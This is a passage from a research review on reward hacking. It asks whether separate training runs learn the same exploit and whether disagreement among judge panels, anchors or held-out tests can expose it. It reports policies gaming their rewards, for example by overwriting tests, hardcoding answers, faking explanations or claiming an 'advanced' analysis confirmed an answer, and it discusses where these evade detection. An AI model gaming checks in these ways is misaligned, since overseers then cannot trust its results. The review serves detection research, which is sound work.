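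Of the 21 runs that started from these models and trained on hard problems, 12 learned an exploit. In all 12, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Three runs against one judge didn't all learn the same exploit first, because fine-tuning had given them different habits.

In another six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns at a time, using three combinations and two seeds for each. The two runs with each combination had similar habits, and both found the same exploit first. Policies that a developer wants to average usually start from the same reference policy and train on the same reward, so they have the same exposures at the outset. These results suggest that they would usually find the same exploit first too.

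Two runs that first learn the same exploit may still end up using different ones. In one pair, both runs first learned to announce that an "advanced" analysis had shown the answer to be correct. The judge accepted this announcement 61 percent of the time, but accepted a fake explanation of the answer 90 percent of the time. By step 300, one run had switched to the fake explanation. The other kept the announcement because it had stopped producing fake explanations, so training could not reinforce them.

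A mixture of those two final policies would use each exploit about half as often as the run that learned it, but it would hack no less overall. The geometric average would weaken both exploits, since each policy rarely uses the other's. However, it could recover good answers only if both policies still gave them a reasonable probability, and a policy that almost always uses its exploit may not.

Problem difficulty also mattered. None of the runs on easy problems learned an exploit. GRPO gives an accepted response more weight when the rest of its group fails, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Whether runs share an exploit can therefore depend on the prompts as well as the judge.

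### Five robot policies open the wrong drawer

Separate runs agreed most closely in a robotics experiment in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored camera images of each attempt. Robometer was better at recognizing the action than the object. Among the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64 and failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts.

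The researchers trained five policies on Robometer's scores and five on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. All ten started from the same policy. The table shows the range of changes across each set of five, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Change in Robometer runs | Change in simulator-reward runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | +9.4 to +11.7 | +11.7 to +17.6 |
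| Failed and opened the upper drawer | 14.1% | +9.2 to +13.5 | −0.4 to +4.1 |

Every Robometer run learned the same mistake, opening the wrong drawer, to a similar degree. Among the original five runs, the largest and smallest increases in the failure rate differed by about 4 points, roughly the margin of error for a single run. Three more runs raised the failure rate by 7.4 to 11.7 points. A mixture of the original five would open the wrong drawer in about 25 percent of attempts, so averaging would cancel almost none of the error.

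The mistake also carried over to a physical robot. Three of the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9, 11 and 9 of their 40 trials, while three policies trained on the simulator's measure did so in 3, 5 and 4. All three runs trained on RoboReward-8B, another reward model for robots, also learned the mistake, much as the language policies trained on different reward models all learned to pad their summaries.

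Luo and colleagues explain the agreement with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt, and most of those were failures with very low scores. This comparison depends only on the reward model and the starting policy, so the prediction is the same for every seed.

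The researchers made such predictions before training on another task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They expected Robometer to encourage stacking the decoy in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Three runs in that arrangement raised the rate of this mistake from 20 to 69 percent on average. In the other two arrangements, training eliminated it. The runs agreed closely within each arrangement.

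### When there is only one run

The runs agreed less clearly when training on the drawer task started from a different policy. All five Robometer runs again opened the wrong drawer more often, by 3.8 points on average, but only three of the increases were clearly distinguishable from zero. A researcher who trained only one policy could easily have concluded that it hadn't learned the exploit.

Single runs are nevertheless common in this field, because training is expensive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of a method for preventing reward hacking, observed no hacking in its pilot runs with a learned reward. Most of these pilots used a single seed, and the paper lists the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap. It also notes that training was short and that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result can't show whether other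 seeds or longer training would have produced an exploit, or whether separate runs would have learned the same one.

A few runs are weak evidence of how often training produces hacking, even when they all agree. If all n runs learn to hack, the true share that would do so could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n), at 95 percent confidence. That lower limit is 5 percent after one run, 37 percent after three, 55 percent after five and 74 percent after ten. The Robometer experiment is stronger evidence than its five runs alone would be, because the researchers repeated it and could explain why every seed should lead to the same mistake.

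## What disagreement between runs can detect

Suppose one of three policies has learned to overwrite the tests on a coding task, while the other two solve the problem. Comparing their answers would expose the hack, whereas averaging the policies only makes it rarer. If all three overwrite the tests, their answers agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the hack.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much comparing the judges on a panel can reveal. The judges are reward models or language models that score the same responses, so applying the results to policies takes extra assumptions.

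### Common and individual errors

Suppose J judges score a response whose true quality is q. Once the scores are on a common scale, judge j gives the score q + eⱼ, where the error eⱼ averages zero over the possible responses to the prompt. Now split each error into a part c that all the judges share and a part uⱼ that is specific to one judge:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Averaging the scores leaves c unchanged and dilutes the individual parts. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean cancels both q and c, so disagreement depends only on the individual parts.

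If every judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the common part has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². This gives

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

The two always add up to σ², so a higher correlation doesn't change the total but reduces the share of the error that a comparison can reveal. The table shows this for five judges with a variance of 1. The last column applies Kohli's formula for counting independent votes.

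| Correlation between judges | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises, the panel's average becomes less reliable while the judges appear to agree more. But low disagreement can also mean that each judge is accurate. Five independent judges, each with an error variance of 0.4, would also show a disagreement of 0.32, but the error of their mean would have a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the correlated panel. A developer who sees only the disagreement can't tell these two panels apart.

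### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores would separate them either. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

Each judge's score for each response is unchanged, so the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and any other statistic of the scores are unchanged too. But the common error has changed from c to c − h. Since the same scores are compatible with any such h, they can't determine the common error.

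For example, suppose all five judges score padded answers two points above concise ones. The scores would be the same whether padded answers really are two points better or are no better and all five judges share a bias toward padding. Adding a sixth judge wouldn't settle which is true without some reason to think it lacks that bias.

The proof allows for information from outside the scores, and logic can sometimes supply it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. This can be established without knowing which claim is true.

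This method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. In a test of 15 open-weight models, 8 to 37 percent of what a typical pair jointly accepted on three of the datasets was false, but contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 percent false. A reward model that always prefers padding would also never contradict itself.

### How much a search can exploit

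Suppose a developer samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Write v for the variance of the mean's error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. The chance that one response's error exceeds t is then at most e^(−t²/2v), and the chance that any of the K errors does is at most K times as large. This becomes small only once t is well above √(2v · log K). The expected overstatement of the chosen response's quality is at most

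√(2v · log K)

apart from any offset that applies equally to every response to the prompt. The chosen response can also be worse than the best one available, but the expected loss is at most twice this bound. It can win only if its error exceeds the best response's error by at least the difference in quality.

With 32 responses and five judges, the bound on overstatement is 1.2 if the judges are independent and 2.2 if their correlation is 0.6. With 1,024 responses, the bounds are 1.7 and 3.1. In this example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 increases the bound more than searching 32 times as many responses does.

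The bound grows slowly, but true quality can still fall as the search widens. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for best-of-n, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Their method for finding the turning point needs responses scored on both proxy and true reward, so it also relies on an outside measure.

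Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that adjust to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero after each adjustment. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition by moving the policy towards responses that every judge overrates. The bound is therefore much better suited to best-of-n than to a trained policy.

### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

An outside measure of quality, or anchor, is usually imperfect too. Suppose the anchor's value is q + η, where η is its error. Each judge's error then appears to be eⱼ − η when measured against the anchor. The anchor's error therefore looks like an error that all the judges share, and it adds the variance of η to the apparent variance of the mean's error.

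A second anchor can remove this distortion. Let ē be the true error of the judges' mean, and let η₁ and η₂ be the two anchors' errors. Measure the mean's error once against each anchor, multiply the two results and average over many responses:

E[(ē − η₁) · (ē − η₂)] = Var(ē)

The other terms vanish if the anchors' errors average to zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation, Afrin and Shihab set the true variance at 0.625. As they increased the anchor noise, the single-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

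The independence assumption is hard to meet. If both anchors shared the judges' bias towards padding, the bias would cancel out of both measurements. For the five judges with a correlation of 0.6, the method would then give a variance of 0.08 instead of 0.68. The assumption is most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate reward model.

The researchers tried that combination on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With 80 pairs of responses, the median variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. This made the resulting guarantee too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

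Without an exact checker, even choosing an anchor is difficult. On open-ended prompts, two reward models from different families had a correlation of −0.21. Trusting the panel reduced quality by an average of 4.0 when measured with one model and 7.3 when measured with the other.

### What panels of real reward models gained

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of existing reward models on responses from two small language models. The only anchor was a Llama-based reward model outside the panels. The table compares one judge with a panel of four judges from three model families when choosing among 32 responses. The last two columns are in standardised score units.

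| Model writing the responses | Judges | Equivalent number of independent judges | Overstatement of the chosen response | Quality lost against the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four judges were equivalent to about one and a half independent judges. This estimate may be too low, because noise in the anchor looks like shared error, or too high if the anchor shared the judges' biases. The panel reduced overstatement by a third or more but improved the choice of response much less.

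A second audit used GSM8K answers, which can be checked exactly. For about 37 percent of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 sampled answers was correct. The mean of five judges picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one. Rules that took the lowest score, penalised disagreement or weighted judges by their errors reached 10.8 percent, but their advantage over the plain mean was well within the margin of error.

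### Disagreement as a warning sign

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement between reward models to decide which pairs of summaries people should compare. From every 16 candidate pairs, they selected the one the ensemble disagreed on most, until they had 4,096 labelled pairs. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

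To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of another reward model, whose preferences they knew exactly. Disagreement between ensemble members was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13 percent of the variance. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separate pretraining makes ensembles more useful, which supports this explanation.

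Afrin and Shihab tried a similar idea in training. They used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, choosing either the prompts on which judges disagreed most or random prompts. Across three seeds, choosing by disagreement raised a separate judge's score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95 percent interval for the average effect ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot doesn't settle whether choosing prompts this way helps. The preference labels in both groups came from the judges' mean score, so any error the judges all shared would have entered both sets of training data.

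Growing disagreement during policy training can still be informative. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the spread of the reward models' scores nearly tripled as the policy trained on their mean. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also found more disagreement where hacking did more damage, but it compared only three training settings. Neither result shows that low disagreement means a policy is safe.

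Nobody had optimized against Kohli's nine judges, yet when they agreed unanimously, they were still sometimes wrong. On the sentence-pair task described earlier, they were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. On the items where the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9 percent of the time. Checking every item with any disagreement would have caught about 90 percent of the panel's mistakes, but would have required checking 68 percent of the items.

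Disagreement revealed less in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on each language model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones. Two such classifiers disagreed on only about 40 percent of the claims that the more accurate one got wrong. Using models from different families made the errors less correlated but barely reduced the number of false claims that both classifiers accepted.

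They also trained a detector to find false claims that two weaker classifiers had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time, but a more accurate truth classifier was better at finding these shared errors, doing so 90 percent of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, the detector's figure fell to about 65 percent.

### Comparing policies instead of judges

Judges score the same responses, while policies write their own. To make policies comparable, a developer can have each run compute the log-probability of the other runs' responses. If runs i and j have reached their ideal policies, with the same reference policy and the same β, the formula given earlier implies

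log πᵢ(y | x) − log πⱼ(y | x) = (rᵢ(x, y) − rⱼ(x, y))/β + a constant for the prompt

The true quality and any error that the two reward models share both cancel. In the earlier example of three runs, run 1 used its quirk with probability 0.08 and the others with probability 0.01, a gap of about 2.1 in log-probability. All three used the shared exploit with probability 0.30, so its gap is zero.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a similar test for ordinary mistakes. If a second model assigns a low probability to the first model's answer, the developer sends the answer for further checking. This can catch an error even when the first model is confident in its answer.

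If all the runs used the same reward model, they share its errors, so disagreement between them reflects only differences in how each run trained. Those differences can still help. In the multiplication experiment, the runs at one learning rate differed so widely that the worst would have stood out. Runs may also start using the same exploit at different times. Comparing early checkpoints could then expose it while some runs still give honest answers, even if the finished policies all agree.

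Comparing runs can only reveal exploits that appear in the sampled responses. If a run hacks in 1% of its responses, more than a third of 100-response samples will contain no hacks. A large gap between runs can be harmless or even a good sign, because one run may have found a correct answer that the others missed.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing models on specific applications, calls agreement weak evidence of correctness and disagreement strong evidence that something needs checking. The system's developers found their first undetected translation error in a migration task when they tried a second model to save money and it gave a different result.

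The closest evidence on policies comes from models that solve problems themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer the same questions independently. On the math benchmark MATH-500, they agreed on 85 percent of the problems, and 99.5 percent of those answers were correct. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, only 76.9 percent of unanimous answers were correct. In the unanimous errors Liu inspected, all the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it didn't fit.

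For programming problems, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the same inputs, even if they were written differently. When all the programs agreed, they passed held-out tests 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent when they didn't. Comparing outputs could expose a policy that hardcodes answers to the visible tests, if the other policies don't hardcode the same answers.

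Separate training runs are probably less independent than Liu's models. The average correlation between errors in Liu's experiment was 0.47 for models from different families, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.68 for repeated samples from a single model. Runs with the same reference policy have more in common than most models in a family. Liu's models also weren't trained against a shared faulty reward for the experiment, and such training could make runs agree on the answer that exploits the reward.

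### Checks outside the group of runs

To find an exploit that every run has learned, a developer needs to compare the runs with something that lacks the exploit, and the reference policy is an obvious candidate. The comparison shows which behaviours training made more common, but not whether they deserved the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found the growth in lists and padding partly this way, and then had to judge for themselves whether the changes were improvements.

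On programming tasks, held-out tests can help show whether a solution is a reward hack. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, uses them because a solution that exploits the visible tests should fail tests the model hasn't seen. It also found hacks that failed the visible tests, so a developer who inspects only solutions that pass those tests will miss some attempts. The held-out tests must run where the policy can't alter them, because a policy that overwrites the test function could otherwise pass both sets.

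Where no such tests exist, people can read a random sample of responses. If the runs use a shared exploit in 30 percent of responses, a sample of ten has a 97 percent chance of including it at least once. Recognising it is harder, since people who prefer long answers may approve of padding as the original annotators did. Still, people seem to make more varied mistakes than language models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5.

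A verifier that works differently from the reward model is less likely to share its errors. Extra judges had not helped Rentschler and Roberts, but true answers to some of the problems did. In the robot experiment, comparing the five policies would have revealed little because they shared the same mistake, which the simulator exposed by measuring the drawer itself.
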